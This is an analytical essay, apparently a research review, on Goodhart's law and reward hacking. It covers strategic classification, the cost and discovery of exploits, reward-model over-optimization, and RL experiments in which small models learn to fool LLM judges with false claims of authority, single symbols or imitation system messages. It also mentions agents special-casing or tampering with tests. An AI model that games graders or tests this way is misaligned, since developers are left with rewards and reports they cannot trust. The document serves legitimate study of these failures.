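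In their opening example, a school uses the number of books in a child's home to decide whom to admit, because it predicts how well the child will do. But books are cheap, and parents who know the school counts them can fill an attic with unread ones. Suppose a book costs 0.05 on a scale where acceptance is worth 2, and the school admits children from homes with at least 100 books. Any family with at least 61 will buy the rest. The school can correct for this by requiring 139 books. A family with 100 can reach that for 1.95, while a family with 99 would have to pay 2 and doesn't bother. The school then admits exactly the children it meant to, but many of their parents have to buy books that nobody will read.

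The correction works because the school knows the price of a book. For a broad class of costs like this one, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for learning a nearly optimal rule from examples, as long as the Jury knows the cost function. The model does not represent willingness, since every Contestant who would gain from changing features does so.

### Telling gaming from improvement

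Hardt and colleagues judge the classifier by each person's original features, so the Jury has to see through every change. A family that buys forty books and reads them counts the same as one that leaves them in the attic. Miller and colleagues distinguish these cases by what the change causes. In their account, a rule produces improvement if people's responses to it raise the average of the quality it is supposed to measure, and gaming if they don't.

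They illustrate this with a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better engineers, or better engineers might contribute more. Under either explanation, contributors are better engineers on average, and an evening spent contributing takes the same effort. But an applicant who responds to the rule by contributing more becomes a better engineer if the first explanation is true, and is gaming the rule if the second is.

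Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules for improvement can't avoid this causal question. Suppose you had a procedure that, given data and a cost function, either returned a rule that produces improvement or reported that there was none. You could use it to find out which of two linked variables, V and W, causes the other:

1. Treat W as the quality to improve.
2. Set the costs so that changing V is free and changing anything else is prohibitively expensive.
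3. Ask the procedure for a rule that improves W.

If V causes W, such a rule exists, because people will change V, and W will change as a result. The proof assumes that wherever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the effect. If W causes V, changing V does nothing to W, and the procedure reports failure. Repeating this for every link recovers the direction of each one, which observational data generally can't provide. Good incentives are still possible, since a designer can run experiments or may already know what causes the quality.

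Cost alone can't identify an off-path route, though some earlier models of strategic classification made it look more informative than it is. Miller and colleagues point out that several of them assume that an action costs nothing exactly when it fails to raise a person's true quality, and that larger improvements always cost more. Under that assumption, you could recognise gaming by its cost. But the modeller has to know which actions improve quality before writing down such a cost function, and Miller and colleagues prove that constructing one requires causal knowledge. Because these models assume that gaming is low-cost, they can't be evidence that it is.

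In one version of the date-range task, the honest fix took less effort than the off-path ones. You can tell the two kinds of fix apart only by checking why the tests pass.

### Whether off-path routes usually cost less

The usual reason for expecting off-path routes to be easier is that they skip the work the goal requires. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) start from this premise in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, writing that a reasoning model hacks its reward when exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the task.

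Part of the premise is true by logic. The honest ways to raise a proxy by some amount are a subset of all the ways to raise it by that amount, so the easiest way overall can't take more effort than the easiest honest way. Dropping the requirement to serve the goal therefore never makes the agent's best option harder. But it may not make that option any easier either, because the easiest way overall may be an honest one. Skipping the work the goal requires saves effort only if imitating the results takes less effort than producing them.

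Gaming a proxy often takes less effort than doing the task well. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems and remark that "formatting is cheap; factual accuracy is expensive". In their model, an agent with limited computation puts too little of it into the aspects of quality that the evaluator misses. As in the older models, the agent knows all its options and never searches for new ones.

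Imitation can also take a lot of work. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention students who put great effort into learning tricks specific to one test's format. Those students may be working as hard as the ones who study. A spammer may have to give up the purpose of a message to get it past a filter. Hardt and colleagues, who tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, note that a spammer whose message links to malware loses a great deal by deleting the link.

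There is a little evidence on how AI systems respond when an exploit takes more work. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. In some versions, they replaced the answer with a calculation of one to three steps, so that 12 might become 3×3+3. With the plain answer, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each added step of arithmetic slowed this down, but the model ended near the maximum in every version. However, three steps of arithmetic may still have been much easier than the original problems, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when the exploit is the harder option. Gaming became rarer when Roth and colleagues buried Wordle answers deeper in the file system, but this made the answers harder to find as well as more work to use. Experiments that make the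 honest work harder and leave the exploit unchanged are a better test.

### A way for stronger agents to game more without searching more

General competence leaves the mix unchanged in the quadratic example, so the cost view needs another reason why gaming would grow with strength. Wang and Huang conjecture that, because honest work has diminishing returns, an agent with more resources eventually gains little from doing more of it. Beyond some level of capability, they suggest, the agent would gain more by making its output harder to evaluate accurately, and it starts to do that.

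Suppose that e units of honest effort earn a reward of √e and that each unit of manipulation earns 0.1. The next unit of honest effort earns 1/(2√e), which is more than 0.1 until e reaches 25. An agent with 20 units of effort therefore puts them all into honest work, while an agent with 100 units puts 25 into honest work and 75 into manipulation. Both agents know about the manipulation and face the same returns. The stronger agent manipulates because it still has effort left after the first 25 units, when more honest work would earn less than manipulation.

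Here the cost view alone would explain why gaming increases with strength, but this result depends heavily on the shape of the returns. In the illustration, each unit of manipulation returns 0.1, however much the agent does. If the first units returned a lot and later ones less, as with honest work, even the weakest agent would do some manipulation and there would be no threshold. Wang and Huang present the idea as a conjecture with a partial analysis. They also assume that honest work has unlimited returns at the start and manipulation doesn't.

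### The objection that agents have to discover their options

All these models start after the agent has found its routes, so they can't show whether a stronger optimizer games more because it searches more widely. Because they include only costs, an explanation based on cost will look complete in them.

Discovering a new route can also overturn the models' conclusions. In the classroom example, suppose the student finds an answer key that adds 3 units per hour to both scores. Two-thirds of an hour with the key then replaces an hour of study, κ drops to 2/3, and every grading scheme that worked before fails. Adding actions to Kleinberg and Raghavan's calculation can lower κ but never raise it, because the agent can always ignore the new ones. In the school example, if families find a supplier that sells books at half price, those with as few as 60 can reach the threshold of 139. In both examples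 the agent switches because the new route takes less time or money, but it had to find the route first.

Efthymiou and colleagues slightly relax the assumption of full knowledge. Their agent may be unsure how much weight the classifier gives to each feature, or how strongly one feature affects another. It then favours features that it expects to matter and whose effects it is more certain of, and it may spread its effort over several even when costs are proportional to use. But it still has the full list of features and knows which ones affect which, so it never discovers an action it hadn't considered.

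Defenders of the economic view reply that people rarely need to discover much. Teachers know that passing on answers would raise scores, and students know that they can look up homework online. Hardt and colleagues and Kleinberg and Raghavan both warn that information about the rules leaks even when an evaluator keeps them secret, partly because outsiders can work them out by watching the decisions. Once one person has found a trick, others can copy it without searching. For a long-established test, the assumption that everyone knows the tricks may be close to the truth.

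These familiar tricks are also hard for the cost view to explain if it counts only effort. Passing on answers takes almost no work, and it was as easy for other teachers as for the one in Greenville. If most of them didn't do it, effort wasn't what stopped them. The models can accommodate this by including the risk of dismissal, or a bad conscience, in the agent's costs. But unless someone measures those costs separately, the models can fit almost any amount of gaming.

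Some exploits are probably just as familiar to AI agents. Special-casing tests is an old trick, and a language model trained on large amounts of writing about software has probably encountered it before starting any task. The economists' assumption fits these exploits, but it fits poorly when an agent has to work out an exploit for one particular environment, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

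## What wider search does when costs stay fixed

An agent that can work out new exploits can usually work out new honest solutions too. A coding agent that reads a whole repository might discover how to tamper with the tests, but it might also find an existing function that merges date ranges correctly. So a wider search doesn't obviously lead to more gaming if costs stay the same, but a simple model shows when it does.

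Suppose every route the optimizer finds earns the full reward, as when all twelve tests pass. Each route's cost is known, and the optimizer takes the cheapest. It takes one whole route, so it never mixes honest work with gaming, as it can when costs rise. Each cost is an independent random draw, from one distribution for intended routes and another for off-path routes. A wider search means more draws from the same distributions.

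When costs stay fixed, finding another off-path route never lowers the chance of gaming, and finding another intended route never raises it. If a wider search finds more of both, the outcome depends on how costs are distributed within each kind of route.

### When wider search changes nothing

Suppose the optimizer finds N intended routes and M off-path routes, with exponentially distributed costs. A route then costs more than c with probability e^(−rc), and the average cost is 1/r. The rate r is r_on for intended routes and r_off for off-path routes.

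1. All M off-path routes cost more than c with probability e^(−M·r_off·c), so the cheapest of them has an exponential cost with rate M·r_off.
2. By the same reasoning, the cheapest intended route has an exponential cost with rate N·r_on.
3. Of two independent exponential costs, each is the lower one with a probability equal to its share of the total rate.

Therefore

P(an off-path route is cheapest) = M·r_off / (M·r_off + N·r_on).

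If intended routes take 10 minutes on average and off-path routes take 5, the optimizer games the proxy two-thirds of the time, whether it finds one of each, ten of each or a thousand of each. Wider search changes that share only if it finds more routes of one kind than the other. With ten off-path routes and one intended route, the share is 95%, and with the numbers reversed it is 17%.

The same result holds for costs that aren't exponential if they have *proportional hazards*. This means that if an intended route costs more than c with probability S(c), an off-path route does so with probability S(c)^θ, for every c and some fixed θ. Replacing each cost c with −log S(c) keeps the cheapest route the cheapest and makes the costs exponential, with rate 1 for intended routes and θ for off-path routes. The chance of gaming is therefore Mθ/(Mθ + N), which again stays the same when search finds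 proportionally more of both kinds of route.

Outside this family, proportional growth usually does matter. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) imagined offering someone a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then k identical servings of each. It seems natural that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott studied models in which each serving has a fixed value plus random noise and the person picks the highest total. He proved that the chance stays the same for every k, whatever the fixed values, only if the noise follows the double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Minus the logarithm of an exponential cost has exactly this distribution, so the proportional-hazards case is the one that meets his condition. If the noise has an upper limit instead, the chance of choosing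 the drink with the highest fixed value approaches 1 as k grows.

### When the cheapest exploits undercut honest work

Costs with a definite minimum behave like Yellott's noise with an upper limit. Let intended routes take anywhere from 8 to 12 minutes, all equally likely, and off-path routes anywhere from 4 to 20. Off-path routes take longer on average, 12 minutes against 10. If the optimizer finds n of each, the chance that it games is

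1 − ∫ (n/4) · ((12 − x)/4)^(n−1) · ((20 − x)/16)^n dx, for x from 8 to 12.

The integral adds up the chance that all the off-path routes cost more than x, over every possible cost x of the cheapest intended route. The last column of the table swaps the two ranges, so off-path routes are cheaper on average.

| Routes found of each kind | Gaming if off-path routes cost 4–20 and intended ones 8–12 | Gaming if off-path routes cost 8–12 and intended ones 4–20 |
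|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 4.3% |

When an optimizer finds one route of each kind, the kind with the lower average time is more likely to win. As the search widens, the outcome depends more on the quickest routes of each kind. In the first version, a quarter of the off-path routes take less than 8 minutes, which no intended route can do. An optimizer that finds ten off-path routes has a 94% chance of having at least one of these. In the swapped version, the unusually quick routes are intended ones, so wider search nearly eliminates gaming even though a typical off-path route takes less time than a typical intended one.

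Wider search has a limited effect if the cost ranges for intended and off-path routes start at the same point. Suppose intended routes cost 4 to 12 and off-path routes cost 4 to 20. When the optimizer finds one route of each kind, it games 25% of the time. This share rises toward a third as the search widens, but no higher, because each intended route is twice as likely as each off-path route to cost very close to 4.

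To predict what a stronger search will do, we'd need to know whether the easiest exploits take less effort than the easiest honest solutions. The usual claim that gaming tends to take less effort than honest work is about typical cases, and we can learn little about the easiest ones from those.

A trained aversion to gaming can reverse the effect of a wider search, depending on which of the two representations described earlier is used. If the aversion is a fixed penalty of 5 minutes on every off-path route in the first version, those routes count as taking 9 to 25 minutes, and gaming falls from 7% with one route of each kind to under 1% with ten. If the aversion instead multiplies the chance of taking a quicker off-path route by 0.1, gaming rises from about 4% to nearly 10%.

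### When only the exploits take searching

Often the honest route needs no search, because the designer has described it or because it is the obvious thing to do. Let it cost 10 minutes, and let off-path routes cost 4 to 20 as before. Each off-path route then has a 6-in-16 chance of being cheaper than honest work. An optimizer that finds k of them games with probability

1 − (10/16)^k,

which is 37.5% for one find, 90.5% for five and 99.1% for ten. Here, wider search alone is enough to produce a large rise in gaming, even though a typical exploit takes longer than honest work.

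Now suppose that a stronger system finds ten off-path routes but can do the honest work in 5 minutes. Only one off-path route in 16 takes less time than that, so the system games with probability 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%. It finds twice as many routes as the system that found five, but games about half as often. It would have to find 37 to game as often as that system. This could be one reason for a falling gaming rate in stronger AI models, even if they are just as willing to cheat.

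If honest work takes less than about 7.4 minutes, that cancels the extra gaming caused by doubling the number of routes found from five to ten. If it takes less than 4 minutes, as it might for the agent that could fix the date-range function by changing one character, the system never games, however many routes it finds. But competence may make exploits easier as well. If the stronger system also halves the time every off-path route takes, the chance that any given one is faster than honest work returns to 6 in 16, and the system games 99% of the time.

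Every optimizer in this example has found at least one off-path route, so P(find) from the earlier split is already one. Finding more routes raises P(choose | find) from 37.5% towards certainty, even though the optimizer's willingness doesn't change. An agent shown a single exploit is therefore less likely to choose an exploit than an equally willing agent that has found ten.

### The four types of Goodhart failure

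The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant separate need different combinations of the availability claim and the cost claim.

*Regressional* failure is the selection for lucky errors described under Goodhart's Curse. It requires only that the optimizer has several options to compare, even if none of them is an exploit and regardless of effort.

In *extremal* failure, selection reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that may read too low in winds above the speed they were designed for. Someone who had learned from ordinary winds how the readings relate to damage would misjudge the damage in a hurricane. Extremal failure requires availability, since the search has to reach that region, and the proxy must stay high there, but the extreme options don't have to be cheap.

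*Causal* failure requires someone to act on the system, whereas the first two types can result from choosing among existing options. For example, a builder who puts up windmills where the wind is strong may put up so many that they slow the wind. When the action is an exploit, the optimizer has to find it and then choose it over honest work.

*Adversarial* failure requires a second agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them. Breeding snakes was an obvious idea, so the scheme depended mainly on whether breeding a cobra cost less than the bounty. They also describe an agent that receives no payment. It learns which metric the regulator will use, then arranges the options so that when the regulator selects those that score well, it also serves the agent's purposes.

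An AI system that games its reward could be an example of either causal or adversarial failure. Special-casing tests is causal failure if the agent is simply the designer's instrument, and adversarial failure if the agent has a goal that differs from the designer's. The costs and the available routes may be the same in both cases.

### Over-optimization in reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens to the goal as selection gets stronger. They studied *reward models*, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of the true preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it as proxies. They then optimized answers to score well on the proxies, using both reinforcement learning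 and *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed

true score = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with α and β depending on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. That sixty-fold increase raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so best-of-n gets further into the harmful region rather slowly.

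This experiment is a good test of breadth with costs held fixed, because sampling an overrated answer takes about as much effort as sampling a good one, and the selection rule uses only the score. The cost claim therefore can't explain the decline. The overrated answers needn't be deliberate exploits. The experiment also separates breadth from general capability. A language model with 6 billion parameters showed almost the same gap between proxy and true score as one with 1.2 billion, and their true scores peaked at about the same amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to over-optimize faster. They tried only two sizes, though.

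Ordinary regressional failure can't account for the fall in the true score. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then for every extra point of proxy score the expected true score rises by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

This fraction is always positive, so the true score should keep rising, as it did in the example of Goodhart's Curse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal failure, in which selection favors answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

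### Errors with heavy tails

Another possible explanation is that the errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution instead of a bell curve. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very large values are rare, but much less rare than in an exponential distribution. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The proxy score is the true value plus an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1, and we keep only the answers whose proxy score is above a threshold.

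At a threshold of 2, 80% of the answers we keep are good. This share falls to 69% at 3 and 55% at 10, and as the threshold rises it approaches 50%, the share we would get without any selection. Being good hardly helps an answer pass a high threshold. To score above 10, a good answer needs an error above 9, which has probability 1/81, and a bad answer needs an error above 10, which has probability 1/100. If the error instead exceeds x with probability e^(−x²), which is a light tail, good answers make up 95% of those we keep at a threshold of 2 and over 99% at 3.

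*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its starting average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly finds that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimizing is useless or harmful. For bounded rewards with independent errors, *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses the error's tail to distinguish continued improvement, levelling off and a return to the starting average.

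Kwa and colleagues mainly studied a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model against a reward model often penalize its *KL divergence* from the original model, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. This penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's answers score above x with probability 1/x², so one in a million scores above 1,000. If training raises that share to one in a hundred, the average reward rises by about 20 and the KL divergence is about 0.08. Training could get the same increase with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 by making one answer in 100,000 score above a million. Almost every answer would then be unchanged, so training would do practically nothing for the intended goal.

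Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that would score unusually well. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. This is evidence against catastrophic failure in those two models, but the models were small, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

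If the tails are light, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the true value, perhaps because the features that earn undeserved reward are also ones that people dislike. They show that light tails protect much less when the errors aren't independent of the true value. In their example, the true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then nearly always come from options in that middle range with large errors. They give the limit of the expected true value as 0, but it should be 1, because options near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. The correction doesn't change their conclusion, because the expected true value still stops growing.

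Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when the error depends on the goal, a thinner error tail can also make the goal fall faster, contrary to the usual intuition. In one example, large errors occur mainly when the goal is low. The density of the error falls off as 1/x^b, and when the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1). A larger b thins the tail but makes the goal shrink faster. When the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, they found a "benign" outcome in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top scorers but the goal keeps rising.

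### Right and wrong answers with different spreads

A simple kind of dependence is enough to make the goal rise and then fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. This is the uniform-cost example turned upside down, with the highest score winning instead of the lowest cost. Let correct answers have an average score of μ_c and a standard deviation of σ_c, let incorrect ones have μ_w and σ_w, and let both follow bell curves. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy improves at first and eventually falls towards zero. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

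n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7 if the averages are 1 apart and about 3,000 if they are 2 apart. So a modest improvement in the reward model can delay the problem until far more samples are drawn, and tests with a few dozen samples may never show it.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. These are the conditions under which accuracy rises and then falls with more sampling, and it did fall in some settings. They also devised a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling there. With the reward model most prone to the problem, the rule improved accuracy where more sampling was harmful.

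### Search takes effort

In all of these examples the number of routes is given, but a real optimizer has to decide how long to look. Return to the case with an honest route that takes 10 minutes and off-path routes spread evenly from 4 to 20, and suppose each look takes s minutes and turns up one off-path route. If the fastest route known so far takes c minutes, another look saves (c − 4)²/32 minutes on average. An optimizer that uses this formula will keep looking as long as the average saving exceeds s.

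With s = 0.5, the optimizer searches until it has a route that takes 8 minutes or less. Honest work takes 10 minutes, so it keeps looking until it finds an exploit that meets the cutoff, and it always ends up gaming. If honest work took 7 minutes, it would never search and never game. But if each look took an eighth of a minute instead of half a minute, the cutoff would drop from 8 minutes to 6, and the optimizer with the 7-minute honest route would always game. This change comes entirely from faster search, since every route still takes as long to carry out as before.

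*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to researchers who try many variants of a method and report only the best score. AI makes each attempt easier, so they make more attempts. How widely an optimizer searches then depends partly on its incentives. When honest work gets harder, the optimizer has a reason to look for exploits, which can raise the gaming rate.

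The exploits found may also be less varied than the model assumes. Ten exploits that all rely on write access to the test folder might be equally easy or hard. If they always took exactly the same time, finding ten would be no better than finding one, and gaming would stay at 37.5% in the example with a 10-minute honest route. And some exploits are much harder to find than others. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, best-of-n can return only answers that the original model might have written anyway. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 answers has a 10% chance of turning up in 100 samples and a 63% chance in 1,000.

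### Optimizers that don't pick the exact minimum

A trained AI system doesn't normally list its options and take the cheapest. It may only choose cheap routes more often than expensive ones, and then the number of routes matters as well as their costs. Suppose an agent picks each route with a probability proportional to e^(−cost/2), the honest route costs 10, and every off-path route costs 11. An agent that always took the cheapest route would never game, but this one games 38% of the time if it knows one off-path route, 75% if it knows five, and 86% if it knows ten. Each additional exploit makes the agent less likely to choose the honest route, even though the exploit costs more.

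However, choosing less strictly by score can help when some candidates are overrated. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that turn images and instructions into actions, with a verifier that scores several candidate actions. With 75 candidates, picking one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, gave better outcomes than always taking the top one, provided that the preference for high scores was neither too weak nor too strong. As the number of candidates grew, the top score became more likely to belong to an overrated candidate, and the random choice relied on the top score less.

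Reinforcement learning departs further from the model. If an agent tries a clumsy exploit early and gets rewarded, it may keep repeating it and never try the cheaper honest route. The order in which the agent finds routes can then matter as much as their costs.

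## Training experiments: which exploit a learning system comes to use

Reinforcement learning (RL) can only strengthen behaviour that a model has produced. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, an algorithm that draws several answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. An exploit that never appears in a group is never rewarded, however easy it is or however high it would score. If the starting model games in only one answer per million, a run that samples 76,800 answers will probably never produce one that does.

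*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this limits what RL can teach. The researchers compared language models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems, giving each model many attempts per problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 9.9% of one set of hard mathematics problems on the first attempt and 67.2% within 256 attempts. After 450 steps of training on those problems, it solved 42.5% on the first attempt but only 64.3% within 256. After RL, the model produced solutions already within its reach much more often, but it had lost a few rare ones. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did give a model new solutions.

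These results concern honest solutions, so applying them to exploits is an inference. They also don't rule out training reaching rare behaviour gradually, by strengthening one step and so making the next more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its starting abilities if training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. An exploit too rare to matter at the start might then become common after the model learns a simpler one.

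### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which exploit a model would learn before they trained it. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge. The judge compared each answer with a reference solution, and its verdict was the only reward. Judges like this sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics at all, such as a single symbol or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns. They defined a pattern's *exposure* as

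exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of answers sampled in each training step (256 here), p is the share of the starting model's answers that follow the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step when training begins. A pattern that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of about 2.6.

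On its own, the model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even if the judge had accepted every one, they would have received fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before RL. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Each pattern had a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, and they rotated the doses across three starting models so that every pattern had each dose once.

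A judge accepts a given pattern at the same rate whatever the dose. If runs with the same judge end with different exploits, the likely cause is how often the starting models produced each pattern. This design comes close to varying only an exploit's availability.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two sets of problems (hard and easy) and the three starting models. Nine used three other judges on the hard problems, and three used a model without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted exploitation as having begun when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted test answers rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

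The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs and was the most frequent in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency.

Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In the main runs, the use of patterns with an exposure below 1.92 never rose sharply within the 300 training steps. The model without planted patterns never learned to exploit the judge.

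The results also show why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its safety as a grader. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet on hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on over 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

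In four additional runs, Lyu and colleagues had the training system reject one pattern outright, as a designer might after noticing an exploit. Exposure predicted which exploit the model used instead in three of the four runs, while acceptance alone predicted it in none. When they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first in the original run, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. This resembles Yudkowsky's story of programmers who ban one drug after another, although the researchers had planted the alternatives themselves.

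### When frequency and acceptance favour different exploits

In the main runs, the planted patterns made up a large share of the fine-tuning data, about a quarter. Lyu and colleagues followed up with six runs that each planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose the pairs so that one pattern was more frequent and the other more acceptable to the judge. Each pair had two runs, and the table shows one of them.

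| Pair | Pattern | Share of starting answers | Judge's acceptance | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | False claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | yes |
| A | Unfinished explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| B | Single symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | yes |
| B | Opening phrase with no answer | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | no |
| C | Unfinished explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | yes |
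| C | Imitation of a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

In pairs A and B, the model first exploited the pattern it produced more often, even though the other would have succeeded more often. In pair C, it first exploited the pattern it produced less often, which the judge accepted three times as often as the other. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first.

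But the exploit that comes first doesn't always last. In three of the four runs with pairs A and B, the better-accepted pattern had replaced the original winner by the end of training. GRPO's comparison with the group average explains why. Early in training, the push that a pattern receives is roughly proportional to

p(a − q)/√(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of all the model's answers that the judge accepts. For the judge in pair A, q was about 21% at the start. Leaving out the square root, which is the same for both patterns, the false claim of authority gets 0.021 × 0.40, or about 0.0085, and the unfinished explanation gets 0.006 × 0.69, or about 0.0041. The false claim therefore takes the lead.

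But as the false claim spreads, q rises toward the claim's acceptance rate of 61%. The false claim is then no better than the average answer, so training stops strengthening it. An unfinished explanation still succeeds 90% of the time, so it can become more common if the model still produces it. In one of the two runs with pair A, the unfinished explanation had disappeared by then, and the model kept using the false claim. So which exploit a model ends up using can depend on how long training lasts and whether an initially rare alternative survives the early steps.

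### Hard problems

The model learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems. Before fine-tuning, it had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times. The experiment had twelve pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same judge and starting model, but one trained on hard problems and the other on easy ones. In seven pairs, the model learned an exploit on the hard problems and none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Three of the other five pairs used a judge that the exploit patterns rarely fooled.

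Exposure alone can't explain this difference, because patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 went nowhere on easy problems. Nor was the judge stricter there. It accepted 14.7% of the patterns on both sets, averaged over the judges and patterns that Lyu and colleagues could compare. What differed was how well the model's other answers did. Early in training, the judges that could be exploited accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. In a group of eight answers, GRPO gives an accepted answer an advantage of

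√(7(1 − q)/(8q)),

which comes to between 1.7 and 2.0 on hard problems and between 0.7 and 0.8 on easy ones. Each successful exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on training when the problems were hard. The false claim of authority, accepted 61% of the time, would get almost no push on easy problems, or even a slight push downward, because an ordinary answer would do just as well.

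This supports a version of the cost claim in which cost is the number of attempts needed per reward. At the starting model's accuracy, a correct answer takes about six attempts on hard problems and 1.3 on easy ones. An exploit that works 61% of the time takes 1.6, which is far fewer than honest work needs on the hard problems and slightly more than it needs on the easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the result.

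### How exposure relates to availability and cost

The frequency of a pattern, p, corresponds loosely to availability, and the acceptance rate, a, corresponds loosely to payoff. An exploit that works more often takes less effort to earn the same reward.

A model might rarely produce an exploit because it doesn't know about it, because it can't carry it out, or because earlier training made it averse to cheating. All three lower p, but only the first two concern availability. Fine-tuning on examples of an exploit could change any of the three, so the planted examples may also have made the model more willing to cheat.

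The acceptance rate also affects discovery. For the purposes of RL training, a model has found an exploit only when it has sampled it and received a reward. If the judge accepts a pattern one time in a hundred, the model will need to sample it about a hundred times to find it in this sense. Exposure as a whole could therefore count as the rate at which the model finds an exploit.

Effort also hardly varied, since most of the patterns were short strings and the reward did not depend on length. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether training favours exploits that take less work.

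The experiment also doesn't show whether frequency or acceptance matters more in general. When a random exploited pattern from the 24 core runs is compared with a random unexploited one, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, acceptance alone 94%, and frequency alone 85%. Acceptance looks more informative than frequency here, but the researchers chose the frequencies, and the highest was only about 13 times the lowest, while acceptance ranged from practically zero to about 90%. In ordinary training, some exploits could easily be thousands of times as frequent as others, and frequency would then matter much more.

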